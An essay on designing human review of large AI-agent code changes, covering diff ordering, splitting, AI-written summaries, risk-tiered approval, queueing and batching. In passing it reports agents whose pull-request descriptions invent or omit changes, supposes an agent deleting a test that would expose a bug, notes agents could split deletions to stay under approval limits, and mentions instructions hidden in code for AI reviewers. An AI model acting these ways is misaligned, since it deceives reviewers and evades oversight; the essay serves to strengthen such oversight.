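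The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. In the shipping example, changing `2 * weight_kg` to `0.002 * weight_g` affects every customer, while the date changes may cover fifty lines without affecting any bill.

Another approach keeps related changes together. The CG-Diff tool starts from each changed function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions it calls, then the functions those call, and so on. Its developers inspected 15 pull requests by hand and judged that a reviewer would need to read 110 of the called functions to understand their callers. Of these, 58 were in a different file from the caller, so a file-by-file view would have separated the two.

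The seven developers who tried CG-Diff found it easier to orient themselves and decide where to go next. However, some functions appeared in several groups, which was disorienting. The shipping example would have this problem, because the shipping function would appear once under each of its six callers. Changes outside any function, such as settings that a whole file shares, were also harder to notice. In a typical pull request, calls connected only about 30% of the changed functions, so many changes would still need to be ordered some other way.

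For the ten-file pull request, a sensible order would be the shipping function, then its callers, then the test, and the date changes last. Reviewers would then read the part that needs the most thought while their attention is highest, and they would see the callers next to the function they depend on. If two people review the change, the tool could reverse the order for one of them so that the same file doesn't come last for both. Neither idea has been tested directly.

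### Separating unrelated changes

The date changes are unrelated to shipping, so the agent could have put them in a separate pull request. Programmers call a change that mixes unrelated purposes *tangled*. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether untangling helps.

The 28 participants were software developers and graduate students who reviewed changes to a small arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Together, the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each change.

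| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found (of 42 chances) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). Participants did not have to approve or reject anything, so a false alarm was a comment reporting a bug that didn't exist. For example, one person with the tangled version wanted to change a method, wrongly believing that only one class used it. Separating the changes may make such relationships easier to follow.

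The experiment does not show that splitting helps reviewers stop bad changes. People with separate pull requests found slightly fewer bugs, though with 14 people in each group this could easily be chance. The result for false alarms is based on seven comments, and the researchers did not correct for running several statistical tests. A change across forty files might benefit more from splitting than one of 100 lines.

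There is still a good practical reason to split. A reviewer who wants the shipping change but not the date changes can accept one and reject the other. (Approving separate changes jointly raises problems of its own.)

Splitting a change too finely is dangerous because a reviewer may approve only part of it. If the tool separates the shipping function from its callers and the reviewer approves only the function, customers pay far too little, as in the earlier example. If the reviewer approves only the callers, the old function treats a parcel of 12,000 grams as 12,000 kilograms and charges 24,004 instead of 28. Either half may look fine on its own, and applying just one wouldn't necessarily crash the program.

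*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a change no further than *chunks*, the smallest sets of changes that a programmer could apply without breaking the tests or preventing the program from compiling (being translated into a form the computer can run). This rule would keep a changed shipping function and its callers together if a test checks the price that the checkout page charges. If the only test calls the function directly, the rule could let the tool separate them. A tool that splits changes should therefore also keep each altered function with the code that calls it.

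### What to fold away

Folding shortens the page, but the reviewer still makes one decision about the whole change. The best evidence on folding comes from two randomised trials that Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues ran at Meta in late 2024 and reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). When a reviewer asked for a change to a colleague's code, an AI system wrote a *patch*, a small edit meant to make that change, which the colleague could then apply.

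In the first trial, both authors and reviewers saw the patches. In the second, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them. Each trial had a comparison group with no AI patches.

| Increase compared with no AI patches | Patches shown to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent viewing it | 6.7% | 1.2% |
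| Total time from submission to closing | 3.0% | 0.3% |

Showing the patches significantly increased the time in review and the viewing time. Reviewers said they felt they had to check any AI patch on the page before accepting the change. With the patches collapsed, none of the increases was significant. Authors still applied patches for about the same share of the comments that called for a code change, 10.7% in the first trial and 10.5% in the second.

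The trials measured time but not errors, so reviewers may have used the extra minutes to catch faulty patches. If they did, collapsing the patches removed a useful check. Meta could accept that risk more easily because the author still had to decide whether to apply each patch. In an approval queue, the reviewer may be the last person to see the change, in which case nobody else will read what the tool collapses.

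The trials therefore support folding optional material, such as an alternative version the agent considered, but not any part of the change that the reviewer has to approve. A folded section is less dangerous than a filter because the reviewer can open it, but many people won't. Participants in the mammogram experiment asked for the optional boxes on only about a third of trials.

Folding can hide a deleted test, and test files are likely to be folded because they are often long and come last. Suppose one of the six callers still passes kilograms, and the agent deleted the test that would have revealed it. The screen could correctly show that all tests pass while the deletion is hidden in the folded file. A heading such as "1 test deleted, 2 changed" would warn the reviewer, unlike "tests updated".

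The tool can also track what the reviewer has opened. CG-Diff lets people mark a function as read, and the mark appears wherever that function is repeated. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing which files a reviewer has opened, commented on or left untouched. When the reviewer clicks "approve", an approval screen could use this to point out that two files haven't been opened, though opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

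### From overview to snippet

Heander and colleagues combine splitting, ordering and folding in one design for reviewing AI-written code. They developed it with JetBrains in workshops with 17 practitioners, mostly software engineers, seven of whom returned to sketch possible tools. The reviewer moves through three levels:

1. **Overview.** Diagrams show which parts of the program changed and how data moves between them. An AI-written *walk-through* explains the change and the reasons for it.
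2. **File analysis.** The tool rates the risk of each file and each line. A second AI, which the participants called the "judge", checks the code and marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.
3. **Code snippet.** The reviewer reads the change chunk by chunk. Each chunk has links to the relevant part of the original request and to the agent's stated reasoning.

In the shipping example, the overview would show that the change affects both shipping and dates. The file analysis might put the shipping function at the top, and the snippet level would show it with its callers.

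The workshop participants proposed rating a file or line as riskier if people had rarely changed it. A shipping function that nobody has touched for five years may deserve care, because a mistake in it could affect every order. But Rahman and colleagues note that files which change often tend to have more bugs. The proposed rating may therefore indicate how much harm a mistake would do but mislead reviewers about how likely one is. The interface should show these two risks separately. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed rating predicts either.

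Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts come from a language model and are as hard to check as the code itself. They want the interface to present the verdicts as uncertain, which a green light does not do well. A green light, like the absence of a risk mark, could encourage reviewers to skip code that still has a bug.

### Is the problem trust or diffs?

Heander and colleagues conclude that reviewing large AI-written changes is "a trust-calibration problem rather than a diffing problem". They use *trust calibration* to mean matching the effort spent on each part of a change to its risk. Agents present easy and difficult code with the same confidence, and reviewers can't question an agent as they would a colleague, so reviewers may feel obliged to read every line equally closely.

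The workshops give this some support. Participants wrote down 64 problems, sorted them into four groups and voted on which were dangerous. The group about trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes. When the researchers later sorted the notes into finer topics, though, "broken code" came up 13 times and "intent misalignment" (code that does something other than what the user wanted) eight times, compared with five for "lack of trust". The researchers set the two most common topics aside because they thought it was better to address them while the agent is writing the code, but finding broken or unwanted code is a large part of a reviewer's job.

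Trust calibration helps reviewers decide where to focus, and a good diff helps them examine the code there. The experiment with the discount bug suggests that both matter. More people found the bug when its file came first, so attention made a difference. But 39% missed it even then, and one participant explained that nothing in the code had looked obviously wrong. A high risk rating might have persuaded these reviewers to look longer. They would still have needed to compare the code with its documentation, which a side-by-side display would make easier.

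The survey that followed the workshops cannot settle the question. The researchers received 97 responses and discarded 54 because language models appeared to have written them. The remaining 43 people watched an animated demonstration of a prototype and rated it. Its three levels scored between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5. Of the 43, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort, 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging trustworthiness, and 63% thought it would help them make better decisions about what to merge.

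The survey respondents were giving their expectations of a tool that none of them had used. About a third of them had also taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages also rated the drafts highly, but they missed most of the errors. Heander and colleagues say their results indicate a direction, and they call for a trial in real development work.

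In written comments, several respondents said they wanted to move freely between the views instead of following three fixed steps. Others said that dividing a change into chunks would help them understand it even if they couldn't apply the chunks separately. A tool could therefore show the shipping change in small pieces, with a single approve button for all of them.

### Summaries and walk-throughs written by AI

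A short explanation helps a reviewer get started. For example, "Shipping weights are now in grams" makes it easier to see why six files contain the same multiplication by 1,000. Coding agents already write descriptions for their pull requests, usually about the right subject. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to score how closely descriptions matched the code changes, and the agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure).

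Agents seem to be weaker at describing a large change as a whole, which an overview has to do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that they were better than people at describing single *commits*, the saved steps that make up a pull request, but worse at summarising the entire pull request.

Some descriptions are badly wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of agent-written pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Their paper, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, also identified the phantom changes mentioned earlier.

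They also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% described phantom changes, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished. Omissions are probably the most dangerous type for a reviewer who uses the description to decide which files to open. If the agent's summary covers only shipping, it won't lead the reviewer to the date changes.

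The 1.7% figure is a rough estimate from a program that checked, for instance, whether the description seemed long enough for the amount of code and whether the file types it mentioned had changed. In a hand-labelled sample, the program caught only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were acceptable. It also could not check whether a detailed description was true. Similarity scores have the same limitation, since "weights are now in kilograms" would probably score almost as well as the correct sentence.

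A description can also match the code and still mislead. Suppose someone asks an agent to give a discount to customers at levels 2 to 4, and the agent misreads this as "above level 2". It writes code that leaves out level 2 and a walk-through that describes a discount for levels 3 and 4. A reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree, because both contain the same mistake. The reviewer can catch it only by checking the original request, so the screen should show the request beside the walk-through.

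Having a different model write the walk-through might help. In the experiment on AI reviewers described earlier, only a reviewer from another model family significantly improved accuracy. But the second model should work only from the request and the code, because it may repeat the first agent's error if it also reads that agent's explanation.

Ordinary software can supply part of the overview without relying on any model's description of the change. It can list the changed files, count the deleted tests and show which functions call which. It can also compare the list of files with the AI's summary and report any files the summary leaves out. In the shipping example, that check would flag the two files with date changes before the reviewer read any code.

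## Choosing which changes a person must see

Ordering and folding make a large change easier to review, but someone still has to read it. When agents propose more changes than people can read, an organisation has to let some take effect without approval. Organisations usually estimate the risk of each change and send only the riskier ones to a person. Reviewers cannot stop a bad change they never see, so rating one as low-risk does the same damage as a filter that hides a real difference.

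### What makes a change risky

Risk has four parts:

- **Probability of error:** how likely the change is to be wrong.
- **Size of harm:** how badly a mistake would affect each person or thing it touches.
- **Reach:** how many people, files or systems it would touch.
- **Reversibility:** how fully and how quickly someone could undo it.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, treats the last three separately. Leaked passwords, for example, are equally sensitive whether they go to one person or a thousand, but their reach differs. The framework also separates technical reversibility from practical reversibility. A company can restore a web page that showed the wrong price, but it can't make customers forget the price.

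Two examples, with invented figures, show why each part matters on its own. In the first, an agent adds topic tags to a company's help articles. In the second, an agent deletes the records of about 40 lapsed customers from a database that has no backup.

| | Tagging an article | Deleting the customers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a mistake | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a mistake | $5 | $10,000 |
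| Average cost per change | $1 | $1 |

A risk score that multiplies probability by harm can rank a wrong tag and a deletion equally, but they need different treatment. Staff can correct a wrong tag whenever a reader notices it, so checking every tag in advance would probably be more trouble than the mistakes are. Nobody can undo the deletion, so a check is useful only before it happens.

The estimate for the deletion is also much less reliable than the one for the tags. Checking a hundred tags is enough to measure a one-in-five error rate, and the tags can never cost more than $5 each, even if every one is wrong. But even 1,000 deletions in a row without a mistake would be consistent with an error rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would raise the average cost of a deletion to $30.

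*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that limit how far an organisation should automate an action, and calls reversibility the most important. A mistake that someone can undo does no harm beyond the time and trouble of undoing it.

Making an action reversible is therefore often better than having someone review it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests default irreversibility scores from 0 to 1. Writing to a file under version control scores 0.10, deleting something that can be restored 0.70, sending an email 0.80 and deleting something permanently 1.00. These scores are starting points for each organisation to adjust, not measurements. In the example, the database could keep the deleted customer records for 30 days, so the company could restore them if someone noticed the mistake in that time.

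Some systems combine several parts of risk in one formula. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a program that repairs faults in servers and calculates its confidence that it could undo each repair:

confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach) × (1 − reversibility)

The program acts on its own if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. Restarting a server has a reversibility of 0.10. If the restart has half the maximum reach, the confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person decides.

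However, "largest reach" means the largest among the candidate repairs for that incident. If a repair with twice the reach is added to the list, the confidence for the same restart rises to 0.775 and the restart goes ahead without approval, although it is no safer than before. A fixed scale for reach would avoid this. The formula also leaves out how likely the repair is to be wrong.

### Proceed, notify or wait for approval

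Many designs sort changes into three tiers. AWS calls them autonomous, notify and approve, and assigns actions to them by impact and reversibility (*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes much the same scheme.

| Tier | What happens | Suitable changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The agent acts and logs what it did | Low risk and easy to undo | Reading a file |
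| Notify | The agent tells a person, who can look or cancel, but doesn't wait for an answer | Medium risk | Saving a draft email |
| Wait | The agent does nothing until a person approves | High risk or hard to undo | Sending a payment |

An agent's independence is a poor guide to the right tier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent that works entirely alone but can only read data may be less risky than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval.

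The middle tier, notify, is the easiest to get wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests giving people a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds, but that doesn't help if the notification arrives at night or during a meeting. The notify tier therefore suits changes that someone can still undo after that time has passed.

The wait tier needs a plan for when no reviewer responds. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a proposed change, the safe default is usually to leave the artefact as it is. Doing nothing doesn't work for an urgent decision, such as blocking an attack on a network. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out approval of each action if a competent person would need longer to review it than the situation allows. The remaining options are to let the system act without that approval or not to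 automate the job.

The designer also has to decide what happens to an action that no rule covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. This is safer than allowing unlisted actions by default, but if the safe list is short, people will get many needless requests and may start to approve them by reflex.

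Rules about single actions can also miss a large change made in small steps. If any deletion of more than ten customers needs approval, an agent could delete 40 one at a time without approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles* describes a related problem where several agents together complete an action that none could complete alone. A limit on how much can change without approval should therefore apply to the running total for a task.

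### How many bad edits slip through

Tiers work well when the type of action largely determines the risk. They help less with thousands of edits of the same type, where the program has to score each one. The best public data on this comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where the edits were made by users, not AI agents. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can only suggest edits to other people's posts. Two reviewer votes are normally enough to apply or discard a suggested edit.

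Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, studied 3,888,805 suggested edits from 2011 to May 2023, of which reviewers had rejected 15.67%. They trained a program on 100,000 edits from before 2023 to predict rejections from 35 features, such as the size of the edit, the votes on the post and the editor's past record. They tested it on 20,236 edits from 2023. Testing on later edits is a good precaution because edits in a real queue are always newer than the training data.

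The program gives each edit a score between 0 and 1, and edits at or above a chosen threshold go to a person. At a threshold of 0.40, people would see 52.3% of the edits, including 80.8% of those that reviewers had rejected. At 0.80, they would see 14.6% of the edits, including 41.7% of the rejected ones.

If 15.67% of edits deserve rejection, 1,000 edits include about 157 bad ones. A threshold of 0.40 sends 127 of those to a person and lets 30 through. A threshold of 0.80 lets 91 through.

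| Threshold | Edits sent to a person (of 1,000) | Bad edits among them (of 157) | Bad edits that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 964 | 156 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 835 | 150 | 7 |
| 0.40 | 523 | 127 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 303 | 99 | 58 |
| 0.80 | 146 | 65 | 91 |

The score is useful, since 146 edits chosen at random would include only about 23 bad ones. But as the threshold falls, finding each additional bad edit takes more reviews. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.40 takes about six extra reviews for each extra bad edit found. Going from 0.40 to 0.20 takes about 14, and from 0.20 to 0.10 about 22. The right threshold depends on how much harm a bad edit does compared with the effort of a review.

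The table's figures also hold only if reviewers stop every bad edit they see. Otherwise, the share of bad edits stopped is the share that reaches reviewers multiplied by the share of those they catch. With a threshold of 0.40 and reviewers who catch 70% of the bad edits they see, that is 0.808 × 0.70, or about 57%, and 68 bad edits get through instead of 30.

### What the score had learned

An edit can be rejected without being harmful. Shanto and colleagues read 690 rejected edits and found that 52.61% made trivial changes to formatting, grammar or wording. Another 19.86% were questions or comments submitted as edits. They classed only 25.51% as incorrect or harmful, and even that group includes pointless code changes, such as renaming a variable.

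If the edits that slip through were a typical mixture, about 8 of the 30 would be harmful at a threshold of 0.40, and about 23 of the 91 at 0.80. The real numbers could be higher or lower, because Shanto and colleagues do not report how well the score identified harmful edits specifically. An organisation that cares mainly about harm would do better to train its score on harmful changes than on everything reviewers have rejected. Past decisions also include reviewers' mistakes, and a program trained on those decisions will learn to repeat some of them.

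The other limit matters more for AI. The feature that best separated accepted from rejected edits was the editor's record. For accepted edits, reviewers had accepted an average of 72% of the editor's earlier suggestions, compared with 50% for rejected edits. If a single AI agent writes every change in a queue, all the changes share the same record, so this feature can't be used to distinguish them.

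Shanto and colleagues also tested three language models that were given the edit and the editor's comment but not the editor's history. On 500 edits, half of which had been rejected, the models were right 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the original program. They identified only 24% to 31% of the rejected edits, compared with 68% for the original program, partly because they accepted edits much more often. The newest of the models is from 2024, and current ones may well be better at judging an edit's content.

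### A risk score in daily use at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Many of these changes come from an AI tool that follows *runbooks*, which are saved instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR keeps a record for each runbook instead of one for the AI as a whole. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed its changes.

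A separate program scores every change for its risk of causing an incident. For runbooks with a strong record, the safest 50% of changes can skip human review. The figure is 20% for other AI sources and, by default, 5% for code written by people. Each change must also pass a set of fixed rules and a review by a language model, with a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that the change is safe.

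RADAR has its own versions of the notify tier. An approved AI change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. Some human-written changes can take effect at once and get human review later. That is reasonable for code that Meta can quickly roll back, but not for a payment.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, then out of 100,000 changes, people would check 10,000, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Over 99% of the changes they checked would be harmless, so even a good risk score leaves reviewers looking for rare errors.

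RADAR reviewed over 535,000 changes and applied over 331,000. Engineers reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Because RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, much of this difference would exist whoever reviewed them. Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but Adams and colleagues don't give separate incident rates for before and after, so their figures don't show how much risk the looser threshold added.

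### Why a nearly full queue is slow

The threshold also determines how long changes wait. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out what happens when people have to check AI output. Their results are theoretical, and the numbers in their examples are illustrative, not measurements of real teams.

The model treats the reviewers as one team that handles one task at a time. Tasks arrive at random around a steady average rate. The average wait before a review begins is then:

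average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

- ***ρ*** (rho) is the share of the team's time that reviews take up, which is the number of arrivals per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. As it approaches 1, the team has almost no spare time to clear a backlog, and *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) becomes very large.
- ***c*²** is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average. Uneven reviews lengthen the wait because many changes can get stuck behind one long review.
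- **The average review time** sets the scale. If everything takes twice as long and arrives half as often, the wait doubles.

Suppose a review takes ten minutes on average and *c*² is 1, which makes the middle term 1. If four changes arrive per hour, reviews fill 40 minutes of each hour. The first term is 0.667 / 0.333 = 2, and the average wait is 20 minutes. If 5.4 changes arrive per hour, reviews fill 54 minutes, the first term is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the average wait is 90 minutes. A 35% increase in arrivals therefore makes the wait four and a half times as long. At six or more changes per hour, the queue keeps growing.

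This reviewer can keep up only at certain thresholds. Suppose agents propose ten changes an hour and a risk score sorts them as well as the one for Stack Overflow did. A threshold of 0.30 would send the reviewer 6.7 changes an hour, which is too many. At 0.40, the reviewer gets 5.2 an hour and the average wait is 68 minutes. At 0.50, the reviewer gets 4.0 an hour and the average wait falls to 19 minutes, but about 14 more bad changes per 1,000 get through without review. A team that wants the lower threshold without the long wait needs more reviewers.

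Agents may lengthen the wait by submitting work in batches. For this case, Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation that replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how uneven the gaps between arrivals are. If that measure is 3, the 90-minute wait becomes about three hours, even though the reviewer has the same amount of work.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Reviewers also decide for themselves how closely to look at each change. In the model, a reviewer glances at a piece of AI output, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and then decides how long to spend on it. Checking reduces the chance that an error escapes, but every minute of it delays everything else in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the reviewer minimises the total cost by ignoring anything with an error probability below this level:

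minimum probability worth checking = *θ* / (*κ* × *K*)

Here *θ* (theta) is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks. *K* is the loss if an error goes undetected, and *κ* (kappa) measures how quickly checking finds errors. A longer queue raises *θ*, which raises the minimum.

In the worked example, *κ* and *K* are both 2. When risky drafts become more common, the queue gets busier and *θ* rises from 0.43 to 1.32, which raises the minimum chance of an error at which a draft gets checked from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of an error would get about half an hour of checking in the quieter queue and none in the busier one, even though more of the drafts in the busier queue are risky.

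This result doesn't depend on tiredness or carelessness, since the reviewer is weighing the trade-offs correctly. A manager could therefore set the official threshold at 0.40 and still find that busy reviewers approve much of what they receive without reading it. If an escaped error did 50 times as much damage, the minimum in the busier queue would fall from 33% to under 1%, provided *θ* stayed the same. Reviewers can respond to high stakes only if they know about them, so a partial remedy is to show on each request how far the change reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

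Skipping checks can also lengthen the queue, because missed errors need repairs later. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways of doing a task. Doing it by hand takes an hour, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but about 15% of drafts later need a repair, which takes well over two hours on average. Including repairs, the AI route still averages 51 minutes per task. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. With these numbers, AI shortens the wait only once about three tasks arrive every four hours.

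### Why sorting leaves people with the hard cases

Sorting by risk changes both the kind and amount of work reviewers get. Suppose 80% of changes take five minutes to review and 20% take 30 minutes. The average review takes ten minutes and *c*² is 1, as in the earlier example, so 5.4 changes an hour create 54 minutes of work and a 90-minute wait.

Now suppose a risk score filters out all the five-minute changes. The reviewer sees 80% fewer changes but has only 40% less work, because 1.08 half-hour changes still arrive each hour and take about 32 minutes to review. The average wait falls to about 18 minutes. If the agents then double their output, 2.16 half-hour changes arrive each hour and need 65 minutes of review. The reviewer can no longer keep up, despite seeing fewer than half as many changes as before the filtering.

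A team should therefore plan by hours of review rather than the number of items in the queue. Real risk scores don't separate quick reviews from slow ones this neatly, because some risky changes are quick to check and some safe ones take a long time. But filtering out routine changes with a score will probably still raise the average review time for those that remain.

The hard cases may also fall on fewer people. Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to take over routine drafting from junior staff while giving senior staff more to verify. Their model doesn't capture this shift because it treats all reviewers as one team, and they consider this one of the most important gaps to fill.

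### Should people leave code review altogether?

If people can't keep up with the queue and check less as it grows, their approval may not be worth waiting for. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should take over reviewing most code changes. Programmers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, he writes, and earlier studies found that they mostly comment on style and small improvements instead of finding deep faults. He argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style, explain changes to colleagues and keep documentation up to date at lower cost.

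Monperrus is especially critical of the common arrangement in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it. AI code can look right and still contain errors that are hard to see in a diff. He argues that careful checking takes so much effort that people approve code that looks good and passes its tests. Their review therefore provides little assurance while delaying the rest of the work. He would have an independent agent review the code and involve a person only when the agent is unsure or the change crosses a risk threshold.

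His answers to the obvious objections vary in strength:

- **An AI reviewer may miss errors and approve anyway.** Monperrus suggests using several different models, requiring them to agree, and training them to say when they don't know.
- **The reviewer may share the author's blind spots.** He proposes specialised models for security. The experiment described earlier, in which only a reviewer from another model family brought a significant gain in accuracy, gives the general idea some support.
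- **An attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code.** He accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem, which human reviewers don't have.
- **Only people can judge a system's overall design or take responsibility for its effects.** He replies that design reviews, requirements and monitoring after release are better places for those judgements than a diff.

The title overstates the proposal. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must be accountable. This is the three-tier system with a small top tier, so the disagreement is about how many changes belong in that tier.

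Whether people can be removed from review depends on what they catch after an AI has reviewed the change. If they catch nothing more, removing them does no harm, however good or poor the AI is. Monperrus doesn't measure this. Much of his evidence concerns how well agents solve programming problems, and the two studies he cites to show that AI review comments are as good as people's date from 2022 and 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, which strengthens his case, but we can't tell from older studies what current models still miss.

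Limited evidence suggests that people add most when they look beyond the diff. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked the two engineers at his financial software company when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One had found a test that passed in the automated checks but failed three out of five times on the engineer's own computer. The other saw little value in reading the diff alone, "like a model would". Two employees' answers to their manager can't settle the matter, but they suggest a narrower job for people than reading every line, which one of the engineers already left to AI agents.

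The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer who sets a condition needs a button that holds the change until the condition is met.

Review has purposes besides finding errors. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 articles and online discussions by programmers to build a theory of how AI affects code review. In their account, careful review teaches people how the system works and gives a team a sense of owning its code. If people stop doing it, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to review the changes that still reach them. Monperrus recognises part of this risk and suggests mentoring and pair programming to compensate. Agarwal and colleagues' theory is based on what programmers believe and has not been tested, and the programmers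 disagreed about whether full automation makes code better or worse.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses AI heavily both to write code and to review it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code and that engineers still give final approval. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer, which isn't allowed to approve anything. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs.

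The right amount of human review also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo programmer whose product has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The same faulty change might waste an afternoon of the programmer's time in the first case and destroy customers' data in the second. A risk score developed for one case would misjudge how severe the harm would be in the other and how many people it would affect, even if it predicted errors perfectly.

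Many reviewers would accept AI-written changes more readily if the submitter did more of the work first. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents generally did not reject changes just because an AI had written them, but they wanted each change to have a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a named person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. To save reviewers' time, an approval queue could check for these before anyone starts a review and return any change that lacks them to its sender.

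## Approving changes in bundles, digests and samples

Even after a risk score has sorted the queue, reviewers may face hundreds of small, similar changes, and the usual remedy is to batch them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "batch review" among the ways to oversee agents that take too many actions for people to approve each one. "Batching" can refer to four different practices, each with a different drawback.

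| Practice | What the reviewer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Decides on each change separately, at a set time | Speed, because every change waits |
| Bundle | Makes one decision on many changes | Choice, because good and bad changes stand or fall together |
| Digest after the fact | Reads a summary of changes already in effect | Prevention, because a mistake does harm until someone undoes it |
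| Sample | Inspects a few changes and lets them decide the fate of the rest | Coverage, because nobody looks at most of the changes |

### Saving requests for one session

The lawyer could ask to see the agent's edits at fixed times instead of whenever the agent makes one. She still decides on every edit, so the main drawback is delay. If edits arrive evenly and her review sessions are six hours apart, an edit waits three hours on average.

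The best evidence on this kind of batching comes from phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned smartphone owners in India to one of four notification schedules for two weeks: as usual, hourly, three times a day (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or none at all. The analysis covers the 237 people who completed most of the daily surveys.

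People who received notifications in three batches a day reported better concentration, less stress and more productive days than those with ordinary notifications, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. But they also worried more about missing something important (3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7). Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but changed almost nothing else. People who received no notifications felt more anxious.

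These results describe how people felt, not how well they made decisions, and reading a friend's message differs from reviewing a contract clause. The results still give some support to a few fixed review sessions a day rather than hourly ones. The worry about missing something suggests that urgent requests should bypass the schedule.

### One decision on many changes

Suppose an agent puts fifty changes into one bundle, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an error. The chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the bundle has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one error.

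| Changes in the bundle | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

A reviewer who finds one error among the fifty must either approve the bundle and let the error through or reject it and hold up 49 good changes. If she weighs the two sensibly, she will reject the bundle only when the error would do more than 49 times as much harm as holding up one good change. She would have rejected the same error without hesitation if it had been presented separately. An all-or-nothing button therefore raises her threshold for rejecting an error, even if she reads every line.

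Letting her remove single items from the bundle solves this, as long as the remaining changes work without them. Removing the shipping function but keeping the code that calls it, for example, would break that code. The bundle then saves her some clicks, but if the errors are independent, she still has to read all fifty changes.

### Inspecting a sample

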